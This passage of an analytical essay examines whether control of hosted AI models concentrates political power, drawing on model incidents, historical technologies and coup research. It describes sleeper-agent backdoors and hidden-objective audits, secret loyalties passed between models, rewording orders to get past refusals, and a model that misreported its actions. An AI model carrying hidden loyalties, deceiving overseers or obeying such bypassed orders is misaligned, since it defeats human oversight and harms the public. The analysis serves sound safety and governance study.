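| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, after its usual review | 500 million weekly users | Users and staff, by Sunday | About five days |
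| CrowdStrike file | CrowdStrike, in a routine release | 8.5 million computers | Users, at once | 78 minutes, then ten days of repairs |
| Starlink | Musk and the staff who obeyed him | At least 100 terminals | Soldiers, at once | Unclear |
| ICC email | Disputed | One official | The official | None; he changed provider |
| Fable 5 | A US government department and Anthropic | Hundreds of millions of people | Everyone, after an announcement | 19 days |

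These cases support the premise about reach, since a few people, or one short text, could change a service for millions of users within hours or days. But nobody in them kept a wide and obvious change secret for long. A central change is powerful because it affects so many users, and those users are also the people most likely to notice it. If the company loses their trust, it may lose their business.

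Users who noticed a change could not always reverse it. They could complain about GPT-4o, and OpenAI had good reason to listen. Fable's users also knew what had happened, but their complaints could not restore the model while the order was in force.

These cases are also a biased sample, because each became public only after somebody noticed it. They can't show how many changes went unnoticed.

### Changes that are harder to see

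Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three small changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, that made it worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains what happened:

| Change | Period | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning before each answer, by default | 4 March to 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 |
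| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic explained the first of these, a new default, inside the product and made it easier to change back. Most users kept it, even though many had complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. A provider can therefore influence most users through a default setting, even when each of them is free to change it.

The bug is better evidence about hidden changes. It got past several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle for an hour, where it made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Different changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation in quality. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, even though it wanted to find it and had all the code.

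The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop in performance on one test only after it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests. These were all accidents in a tool for programmers, who can usually tell when code doesn't work, but a user who asks for a summary of a tax proposal has no similar way to check the result.

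Suppose a provider makes a model slightly more favourable to one side of a political question, so that 52% of its answers lean that way instead of 50%. Nobody could notice this from a few conversations. A tester who compares the two versions, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change needs about

n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

answers from each version, where 7.85 follows from the two chosen risks and 0.25 is the variance of a fifty-fifty outcome. At 500 tokens per answer and Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, all 19,600 answers would cost about $200.

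Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than choosing the right question and collecting answers before the change, since the old version may not be available afterward. Testing 100 questions would cost about $20,000, and chance alone would make around five appear to have changed. Regular testing by outsiders could still catch a bias that no individual user would notice.

Rare behaviour is harder to find. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 100,000, a tester who tries 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A service with a billion conversations a day would produce 10,000 cases daily, but each affected user would see only one strange answer.

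### Whether a model's opinions influence its users

A small bias matters only if it affects what people think or do. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The participants then answered a survey about their own views, and 500 independent judges rated the posts. The assistant moved both the posts and the survey answers towards the side it favoured.

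The experiment resembles the situation that matters here, because the participants were trying to write something and had not asked for a debate. But it measured their opinions immediately afterwards, about a question on which many people probably have no firm view.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied open persuasion on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than tailoring the arguments to the individual. These percentages are relative, so a 27% improvement would take a model that moves opinion by 8 points to about 10. The same methods also made the models less accurate, so a fact-checker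 might spot a model tuned this way.

A host can make both changes centrally, and the easier one takes only a new prompt. Still, people who agree to discuss politics in an experiment pay more attention to the arguments than people asking for a recipe.

Conversations with an AI model can have lasting effects on what people believe. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. But the model was using evidence to argue against false beliefs, and it may be less effective at making people believe something false.

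Nobody has shown that a slight bias in everyday answers changes the opinions of a whole population. If it changed the mind of one user in 200, a service with 500 million users would change 2.5 million minds. But those users also read the news and talk to their friends, and many use other models, so an effect found in one experiment doesn't simply multiply by the number of users.

### Whether testers can find planted behaviour

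Someone could train a model to behave normally until a particular signal appears, instead of making every answer slightly biased. For *Sleeper Agents*, a research paper, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The planted behaviour survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. One safety training method, which provokes bad behaviour to train it away, taught the models to recognise the signal more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

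A tester who doesn't know the signal may therefore see nothing wrong. It can be easier to look inside the model. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) describes a simple statistical test of the network's internal activity. Given one case in which such a model was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, the test could tell them apart more than 99% of the time. But researchers had planted the behaviour in these models, and a planted behaviour of another kind might not leave such a clear trace.

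*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) made the search more realistic. The researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them the goal. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer can, and failed to find it.

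One team's failure is weak evidence that questioning a model can never be enough to find planted behaviour. The teams also knew there was something to find, which users of a commercial model usually don't know. Even so, the best methods for finding planted behaviour require access that only the host can give. If the host's leaders wanted the behaviour there, they would also decide which auditors could see the weights.

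### Checks on central changes

Staged release sends a change to a small group first and waits before extending it. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later promised to stage its releases. Staging works well for crashes because they are hard to miss, but OpenAI's small-scale trial of GPT-4o made the flattering version look better. Anthropic has since promised longer trials and broader tests for changes that might make Claude Code less capable, and separate tests of every change to its system prompt.

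After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, even if other results looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes continued a task without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The cancellation is good evidence that testing before release can stop a faulty model from reaching any users. It is weaker evidence that testing can stop deliberate misuse, because a person who wants to plant something will try to avoid the tests, as Grok's editor avoided xAI's review.

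Some providers let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model so they can test new weights before adopting them. CrowdStrike's customers could already stay one or two versions behind on its main software, but that option didn't cover the faulty file, which arrived by a separate route. The company has since promised them more control over such files. Similarly, a customer with fixed weights may still be subject to a new filter, and loses the fixed version when the provider withdraws the model.

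Publishing system prompts makes one kind of change visible. After the May incident, xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. People do read published prompts, as Willison's quotation from Claude's shows. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. They can't confirm this by asking the model, which may invent an answer. A provider could also train the same instruction into the model's weights, where no reader would see it.

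Using several suppliers protects a customer against a change by one of them. It also makes hidden changes easier to find, since one model's answers can shift while the others' stay the same. But the protection may be weaker than it looks. In IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026), the security adviser George Gerchow points out that five or six software suppliers may all use the same model, so suspending that model affects them all. A customer who wants real alternatives has to ask each supplier which model it uses.

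A local copy gives the strongest protection against later changes, although its user doesn't get the provider's fixes. A hospital with one can compare this year's answers with last year's without wondering whether someone has replaced the model. But the copy also includes any behaviour that someone planted before publication. Experts with access to the weights could search for it using the methods that worked for the three successful teams, though few hospitals employ such experts.

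Running software locally doesn't by itself protect users from a developer's decisions. CrowdStrike's program ran on its customers' own computers, but it was still able to crash them because they accepted the company's files automatically. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model and lets the model's developer install every update is in much the same position as the users of a hosted model.

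## Comparisons with earlier technologies

AI is not the first technology that is cheap to copy, or the first that a few people could control on behalf of millions. Six earlier ones can help separate the effect of cheap copying from other causes:

| Technology | Cost of one more copy or user | Can the owner or state exclude others? | People needed to operate it | Who could overrule the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
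| Printing | Mostly paper | Poorly, once presses had spread | A few per press | Licensers, within one country |
| Broadcasting | Nothing per listener | Rival stations yes, listeners hardly | Dozens per station | The state, or soldiers in the building |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, with scarce material | Fairly well | Many thousands | Heads of state |
| Satellite navigation | Nothing per user | Yes, from full accuracy | About ten on duty | The US president |
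| Desktop operating systems | Almost nothing | Partly, by law | Thousands to develop, one to use | Courts |
| Encryption software | Almost nothing | Hardly at all | One | Nobody in practice |
| Hosted AI model | Compute for each answer | Yes | A technical staff | Directors, chip owners, governments |
| Open-weight AI model | Compute for each answer | Hardly at all | One, with enough chips | Nobody, for a private copy |

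### Printing

Most of the work of printing a book went into setting the type. After that, two workers at a hand press could print about 250 sheets an hour, and the main cost of another copy was its paper. Presses spread quickly. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the mid-1450s, and by 1500 presses had operated in more than 200 European towns.

English governments tried to regain control by limiting the equipment. From 1557 the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, had a near-monopoly on printing and the right to search for illegal presses. In 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court, limited the trade to about twenty master printers and four makers of type, and required a licence for every book. Presses were bulky and so harder to hide than pamphlets, and printers needed a supply of metal type, so it made sense to watch the few people who made type.

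England's licensing of printing worked only while the state could enforce it. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, as civil war approached, and printers soon produced thousands of pamphlets. Parliament restored licensing in 1643. The next year, John Milton published *Areopagitica*, his attack on licensing, without a licence. The last licensing law lapsed in 1695. Even a strong government had no power over presses in another country, and printers in the Dutch Republic and Switzerland supplied French readers with books that French censors had banned.

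Publishers of printed books, like developers of open-weight models, cannot change or recall the copies they have distributed. But a few workers with a second-hand press could also print something new. People who download a model can copy and alter it, but very few could afford to train another one as good. A few hundred presses therefore provided more independent sources than a million copies of one model's weights do.

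### Broadcasting

A radio transmitter reaches every receiver in range at no extra cost per listener, but two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. In 1926, a US court ruled that the government could not assign frequencies. Nearly 200 new stations went on air within months, many of them interfering with existing ones, and Congress set up a licensing commission the following year. Britain gave the BBC a legal monopoly on radio that lasted until the 1970s.

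Broadcast licensing gave states a say over who could speak to the whole country at once. Soldiers attempting a coup have often gone straight to the radio or television station to gain that reach. Officers elsewhere are less likely to resist if they believe the coup has already succeeded, so the soldiers don't need to convince the public that it is right.

Seizing one broadcast station is not enough for a coup to succeed if people can hear another. In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers and its radio station, but conscripts with transistor radios heard President de Gaulle forbid them to obey the generals, and many refused to cooperate. In July 2016, Turkish soldiers made a newsreader at the state broadcaster announce that the army had taken power. President Erdoğan asked people to go out into the streets in a video call shown on a private channel, and the coup had failed by morning.

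States have therefore also tried to limit what people can receive. Many Soviet homes had a wired loudspeaker that carried only state programmes, and the authorities jammed foreign stations. George Orwell recalled in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb* that people had once expected radio to promote understanding between nations. He thought it had instead become a way of insulating them from each other.

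A hosted AI model resembles a broadcasting station in that one organisation decides what reaches everyone. But a station sends everyone the same words, so any listener can record them and complain. A hosted model gives each user a different answer in private, so bias is harder to detect than in a news broadcast. A hosted model is also harder to seize. Soldiers who capture a studio need only a microphone and an announcer they can intimidate, but to control a model after capturing a data centre they would need passwords, keys and engineers willing to use them.

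### Nuclear weapons and Orwell's rule

Orwell's essay is mainly about how hard atomic bombs are to make, a question he thought people had neglected after Hiroshima. He proposed as a general rule that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. By this rule, tanks, battleships and bombers help the state, while muskets, rifles and hand grenades help its opponents. He credited the musket, which workshops almost anywhere could produce, with making the American and French revolutions possible.

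The atomic bomb, like the battleship, was expensive and difficult to build. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the cost at $2 billion, as much as nine days of the war cost. About 125,000 people worked on the American project at its peak. Orwell thought only three or four countries could make such an effort. He expected two or three superstates to acquire the bomb, tacitly agree not to use it on each other, and dominate everyone else.

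Orwell was right that the bomb would stay in few hands. Eight decades later, nine states have nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers have not used them on one another. But he also expected the outlook for subject peoples to become even more hopeless, and over the next thirty years dozens of colonies won independence from Britain and France, both of which had the bomb by 1960. The bomb's power to destroy cities was of little use for governing colonies. Orwell's rule therefore predicts who will own an expensive weapon better than it predicts what the owners can do with it.

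The rule leads to two different conclusions about AI, because a leading model is as expensive to develop as a battleship but as easy to smuggle as a rifle. Atomic bombs are different because every copy is expensive, requiring several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of enriched uranium. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. But the Soviet Union didn't test that bomb until August 1949, because it had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only chips to run it.

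Chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that international arrangements like those for nuclear technology may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. The largest data centres are big enough to monitor. But plutonium has few uses, so anyone who wants it attracts attention, whereas chips running a stolen model look the same as chips running a bank's customer service.

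Command over nuclear weapons is extremely concentrated. A US president can order their use without anyone else's approval. To launch a land-based missile, two officers in its control centre must turn their keys together. This protects against a rogue officer but not a rogue president, unless the officers refuse. Similarly, requiring two engineers to approve a copy of a model's weights protects against a rogue engineer but not a rogue head of their organisation, unless the engineers refuse.

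### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is probably the closest precedent for a hosted model. Its satellites broadcast time signals that receivers use to calculate their position. The system can serve "an unlimited number of properly equipped users" at once, according to the US Space Force's 2nd Space Operations Squadron.

Very few people operate GPS. The main squadron has about 115 members, and a crew of at least ten is on duty at any time, always under a military officer's command (GPS World's *Who runs GPS?*). The operators work in a single room near Colorado Springs, where they control 38 satellites with billions of users (GPS World's *Who are the GPS operators?*).

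Until 2000 the US government deliberately degraded the public GPS signal, a practice it called Selective Availability. It added small false variations to the satellites' clocks, which misled receivers because radio waves travel 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds. Military receivers could remove the error. The same satellites supplied two versions of one product, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, and the operator decided who got the better one.

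President Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced on 1 May that the United States would stop degrading the signals. He acted on a recommendation from the secretary of defense, who had consulted several other departments and the director of central intelligence. Just after midnight in Washington, the error disappeared within a minute or two at monitoring stations from Alaska and Kenya to Antarctica. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that at a station in Kentucky, 95% of positions fell within 45 metres of the centre with the error and within 6.3 metres without it. This is an unusually clear example of one decision affecting every user without any action on their part, in this case to their benefit.

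The government had other reasons to stop degrading the signal. The error was much the same for every receiver in an area, so a ground station that knew its own location could measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran such stations for ships and achieved an accuracy of 1 to 3 metres, so one part of the government was spending money to undo what another part had done. Clinton also said the military had shown it could deny the signal in a single region, which made a worldwide error less necessary.

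Other states did not want to rely on American goodwill. The fear that Washington might switch off GPS had driven Europe's Galileo system since the mid-1990s, according to SpaceNews, although US officials insisted that a joint civil and military board oversaw GPS. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the main reason for building the system and stresses that it is under civilian control. *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System* (2016), published by China's State Council Information Office, also emphasises independence and national security.

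Wilson (2017), in *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States*, quotes a retired Chinese general on why China built BeiDou. The general said that during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996, China's army lost track of some of the missiles it had fired and blamed an unexpected disruption to GPS. That was how "we made up our mind" to build a global system, whatever the cost. Wilson dates the programme's start to 1994, so the crisis can't explain why it began, but it may explain why China kept paying for it. By his figures, China spent or planned to spend between $9 billion and $10.6 billion by 2020 on a service it could already get for free.

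Building four global satellite navigation systems is wasteful by the standard of natural monopoly, because one constellation can serve everyone, but it has reduced American control. Wilson reports that by 2015 almost 60% of available receivers and chips could use at least two systems, at little extra hardware cost. All of those included GPS, so the United States had kept its users but lost much of its power to leave them without a signal. It had also decided in 2007 to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal worldwide.

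Outsiders can interfere with GPS too. *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (Goward, 2026) describes work by researchers at the University of Texas and Stanford to trace a powerful source of interference to particular satellites. A jammer can stop people from using GPS, and someone who cut the internet connections of a model's host could similarly stop people from using the model, but neither attacker would gain control of the system.

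Alternatives may be harder to rely on in AI than in satellite navigation. A system accurate to ten metres shows a driver which street the car is on about as well as one accurate to two, but a slightly weaker AI model may lose a contest with a stronger one. A position also has a correct answer, so a receiver that uses several systems can detect when one of them is wrong. When three AI models disagree about a tax proposal, users can't tell from the disagreement which one someone has tampered with.

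### Desktop operating systems

An operating system is the program that runs a computer's other programs. Microsoft's operating systems, MS-DOS and later Windows, had more than 90% of the market for ordinary PCs throughout the 1990s and at least 95% by the end of the decade, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999) in the government's antitrust case against the company.

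The court found that any company that had written an operating system could produce millions of copies at relatively low cost, so it did not regard cheap copying as Microsoft's special advantage. The obstacle for rivals was a network effect, in which people wanted the system with the most programs and programmers wrote for the system with the most users. Windows had more than 70,000 programs. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract programmers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp, but stopped trying in 1996. At its peak, OS/2 Warp had about 2,500 programs and 10% of the market. Apple's system had more than 12,000 programs, but Apple still couldn't limit what Microsoft charged.

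IBM tried to imitate the parts of Windows that other programs relied on, so that Windows programs would run on its own system. It invested heavily but failed because Microsoft kept adding new parts, and a rival that was always one version behind could not promise customers that all Windows programs would work. A developer competing with the leading AI company faces less of this problem, because people give instructions to every model in ordinary language and a rival's model can be useful without reproducing the leader's behaviour exactly.

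In June 2000 the court ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other programs, according to The Sedona Conference. The split never happened. An appeals court sent the question of remedies back to the lower court, and the federal government then agreed to a settlement that set rules on Microsoft's conduct. Several states also won a requirement that Microsoft disclose how Windows communicated with servers, so that other companies' servers could work with Windows.

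People still disagree about whether the judgment helped. In 2011 the US Department of Justice said that Microsoft no longer dominated the industry, and credited the judgment with helping cloud services and mobile devices to develop as rivals. The Colorado Attorney General's *Lessons from Microsoft* (2025) quotes the economist Carl Shapiro, who thinks the judgment stopped the illegal conduct but did "nothing significant to affirmatively restore competition".

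The figures fit Shapiro's view of the desktop quite well. Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026) reports that Windows still accounted for 56.55% of web traffic from desktop computers in June 2026. All the systems it lists, including Windows, add up to only 78.5%. The rest of the traffic came from systems that the counters couldn't identify or that Linuxiac left out. Windows accounted for 72% of the traffic from the listed systems.

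Microsoft lost much more ground because people began to use smartphones. In March 2017, Google's Android passed Windows in share of web use across all kinds of device, 37.93% to 37.91% (Fortune, 2017). By late summer 2025, the shares were 43.32% and 30.28%, according to BornCity's *Operating system/Windows share (End of September 2025)* (2025). The judgment may have kept Microsoft from obstructing the companies that built the new systems, but web traffic can't show what Microsoft would have done without it.

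Microsoft also had less control in 1999 than its market share suggested. A typical copy of Windows 98 was stored on its owner's disk, and many of those computers went online only occasionally. Microsoft could decide what the next version contained, but it could not rewrite or switch off the copies in use. Unauthorised copying was common but did little to end the company's dominance, because people with pirated copies still gave programmers a reason to write for Windows. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose weights leak might lose control of those copies and still set the standard that everyone else follows.

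### Encryption software

Encryption is the clearest example of governments losing control of a technology because it was easy to copy. Governments did most of the advanced work on encryption until the 1970s. In 1978, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published RSA, a method that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Anyone who knew enough mathematics could then write a program that used it.

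The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In the mid-1990s, American companies could generally sell only programs with 40-bit keys abroad. Such a key has

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying them on a network of computers. The American version of the same browser used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values. The rule therefore mainly gave foreign customers a reason to buy from someone else.

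U.S. export rules failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Supporters later exported the program's code as printed books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

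In 1993 the government tried a different approach with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but give the police a way in. Two government agencies would each hold half of a chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority. The following year Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep the encryption while blocking police access. A chip would work only with another that sent a valid identifying code, but the check on that code was only 16 bits long, so a forger could expect to pass it after about 65,536 attempts.

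The flaw was embarrassing, but engineers could have fixed it. The harder problem was that people had little reason to choose a telephone with a government key when software without one was free. The government had given up on the chip by 1996 and lifted most of the export limits in 2000.

Open-weight models resemble PGP in that a single release is enough to make them available, and nobody can recall it. The resemblance is weaker when users face a stronger opponent. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, and a message that it encrypted properly in the 1990s was safe even from people with far bigger computers. Extra strength hardly matters once encryption passes a certain threshold, but AI has no known threshold of this kind, so a person with last year's model and one server remains at a disadvantage against a company with this year's model and a million chips. Misuse also differs, because encryption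 can hide a criminal's plans, while an AI model may help carry them out. Vermeer suggests that the rules for genetic engineering might suit AI that is accessible and very risky, and advises caution about following the example of encryption.

### The people who run the system

None of the six technologies could do the work of the people who ran it. Printing presses needed people to set the type, and transmitters needed people to write the news. GPS comes closest to running itself, but it still needs ten people in the control room and others to train them and maintain the equipment. An owner who wanted to misuse any of these systems had to find staff willing to cooperate.

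Staff have sometimes refused orders or used their own judgment. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, and he correctly reported a false alarm. He had no authority over Soviet missiles, but his superiors relied on his reports.

AI could weaken this check because it does skilled work. A host needs engineers to release new versions, reviewers to examine changes and guards to watch for intruders. If a model could do these jobs, the host would need far fewer people, and those who remained would have less reason to think that refusing would stop anything. In 2023, OpenAI's board backed down because the company was worth little without its staff. Earlier technologies don't show what happens when the system itself can replace the staff, which is the main reason not to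 take comfort from the cases in which control turned out to be limited.

### What went with concentrated control

Earlier technologies show no consistent link between cheap copying and concentrated control. Copying was cheap in printing and encryption, where control broke down, but also in broadcasting and satellite navigation, where control held for decades. Control of nuclear weapons became concentrated even though each extra bomb was expensive.

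A supplier's control depended largely on whether users received a continuing service or kept a copy. Radio listeners and GPS users relied on a signal that the operator could change or stop, while book readers, PGP users and owners of Windows 98 had their own copies. A hosted AI model is like the radio and GPS signals in this respect, and so is Windows now that it installs updates automatically by default.

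Scarce and conspicuous equipment also helped keep control concentrated. A government can find a transmitter, a plutonium reactor or a satellite control station much more easily than a disk containing PGP encryption software. Printing presses were easier to find than disks but harder than transmitters, and licensing them was partly successful. States usually reinforced the concentration by allocating radio frequencies, building the satellites or keeping the weapons for their own armed forces. Microsoft had no such equipment and little help from the state beyond copyright, but its customers stayed because other operating systems had too few programs.

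Control over earlier technologies usually weakened when people found another source that the original supplier couldn't restrict, such as a Dutch printer, a private television channel, China's BeiDou satellite navigation system or a phone. Few such alternatives appeared for nuclear weapons, where a newcomer had to produce its own plutonium.

These six cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot prove a general law, but they are a reason to consider AI models one by one instead of asking whether AI as a whole is like printing or like nuclear weapons. A model small enough to run on a phone has almost none of the features that went with concentrated control. Kimi K3 is also free to download, but holding it in memory at two bytes per weight takes at least 40 Nvidia H200 chips. Most of its users therefore have to rely on a host, even if they have their own copy.

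## From control of AI systems to political power

The fifth premise of the argument about control is that control of widely used AI systems gives power over people. This premise is most plausible if those systems could do the jobs of the people whose cooperation rulers now need. For example, a president who orders an arrest needs police officers to make it, a court to hear the case and guards to hold the prisoner, and any of them can refuse.

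### Why rulers need cooperation

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, explains this dependence with selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the ruler in office. In a democracy that is about half the voters, but in a dictatorship it may be only a few hundred officers and officials.

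The size of the coalition affects how a ruler treats everybody else. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on staying in power. Each member of a coalition of 1,000 people could receive $1 million. In a coalition of 10 million voters, each could receive only $100, and most of them would probably prefer the roads and schools that the $1 billion could buy. Rulers with large coalitions therefore tend to spend more on things that benefit everyone.

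Members of a small coalition also have good reason to stay loyal, because a new ruler would choose new supporters. If the coalition has 1,000 members and the selectorate a million, someone who helps a challenger to power has only about a 0.1% chance of a place in the next coalition. Until now, even rulers with very small coalitions have needed some people to support them. If machines did the coalition's work, a ruler would need to reward fewer people, and might also have little reason to provide roads and schools.

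Coup plotters depend on cooperation too. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers facing a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side without fighting other soldiers, so each acts on what he expects the rest to do. Even a sitting president can fail to get that cooperation. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The troops didn't remove them, and 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, which ended about six hours after it began.

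### Three risk factors for a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that very advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation, allowing a small group, or even one person, to take over a state, including an established democracy. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its report concerns systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, and identifies three risk factors.

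One way control of AI systems could become political power is through an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. An army might buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In many countries the head of state is legally the commander-in-chief, a country under threat would be in a hurry, and people may not trust a machine to judge whether an order is lawful. Military AI today follows instructions and leaves legal judgments to its human operators. If robots replaced the operators as well, there might be nobody able to refuse an unlawful order.

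A secret loyalty is another route to political power. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do a company's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Each model would then build it into its successor, until one of them was used in military equipment. No human employee would have to know. Testers without access to a model's weights can already struggle to find planted behaviour, and they would do worse if the company's AI were much better than theirs. Forethought concedes that the method isn't practical yet, because adding a secret loyalty takes a lot of technical work that would be very hard to hide from colleagues.

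The last is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. A few executives or officials with sole use of them could plan, hack and design weapons on a scale nobody else could match. Many employees can use their company's newest models today, but a company might restrict the most dangerous abilities to its leaders, or replace the researchers who now need access.

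Forethought describes four ways to use military AI in a coup. A leader could give orders to robots built to obey that leader, a developer could activate a secret loyalty, an attacker could hack the robots, or a group could secretly build its own force. The first three require the state to have already deployed autonomous weapons. The plotters wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

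These routes make the fifth premise more specific. Having a billion users does not by itself give the company that hosts the world's most popular chatbot any of the three advantages. The company would also need its AI to hold positions in the state, or to be far better than everyone else's at something useful for taking power.

### What changes when officials are copies

A ruler who wants 10,000 loyal officials has to find, reward and watch each of them, but can get 10,000 loyal copies of a model by training it once and paying for the chips. The copies also tend to act the same way in a given situation.

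Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If 100 copies of a model replace them and always decide alike, the chance is only 5%. A single refusal matters most when the plan depends on secrecy, because one person who goes to a journalist can expose it. If the plan is already public, the leader may be able to dismiss whoever refuses and carry on, so it could take ten refusals to stop the work:

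| How the 100 decide | At least one refuses | At least ten refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 99.4% | 2.8% |
| Half the time independently, half the time all alike | 52% | 3.9% |
| Always all alike | 5% | 5% |

By the second measure, identical copies are slightly safer than independent officials, because if one copy refuses, the other 99 do too. Real officials are not independent either, since seeing colleagues obey or walk out may make someone more likely to do the same. The 99.4% figure is therefore probably too high for people.

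Copies also do not always decide alike, because a model usually picks its words partly at random, and copies in different jobs receive different documents and instructions. If the 5% chance of refusal means that any copy refuses in one conversation out of 20, then 100 copies behave much like 100 independent officials. If it means there is a 5% chance that training produced a model that refuses such orders, all 100 will probably do the same thing. Faults in commercial models have followed both patterns. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o had a general tendency to flatter people, while the bug that made Claude forgetful affected only sessions left idle for an hour.

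The dispositions that copies share can also protect against a coup. If a developer trains a model to refuse unlawful orders reliably, every copy will refuse, and nobody can bribe the copies or threaten their families. That would be a stronger check than human officials have usually provided.

The leader may be able to get around the model's refusals by testing orders in private. Suppose the model refuses 99% of the ways an order could be worded. Someone who tries 300 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then send it to every copy. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to help write justifications for such orders. An official who refuses to join a plot remembers being asked and can warn others, but a model may retain nothing after the conversation ends, unless the system keeps logs that the leader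 can't delete. A leader who holds the weights could also retrain the model.

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, which would limit the effect of a flaw in any one model. If three unrelated models each had a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse would be only about 14%. If each had a 90% chance, the chance of at least one refusal would be 99.9%. Using several models is therefore most useful when each is fairly reliable.

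### Decisions that move to headquarters

Centralisation can also happen for ordinary business reasons. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning couldn't work because the knowledge it requires is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is too local or too hard to put into words to pass on to a planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* whether advanced AI would change that.

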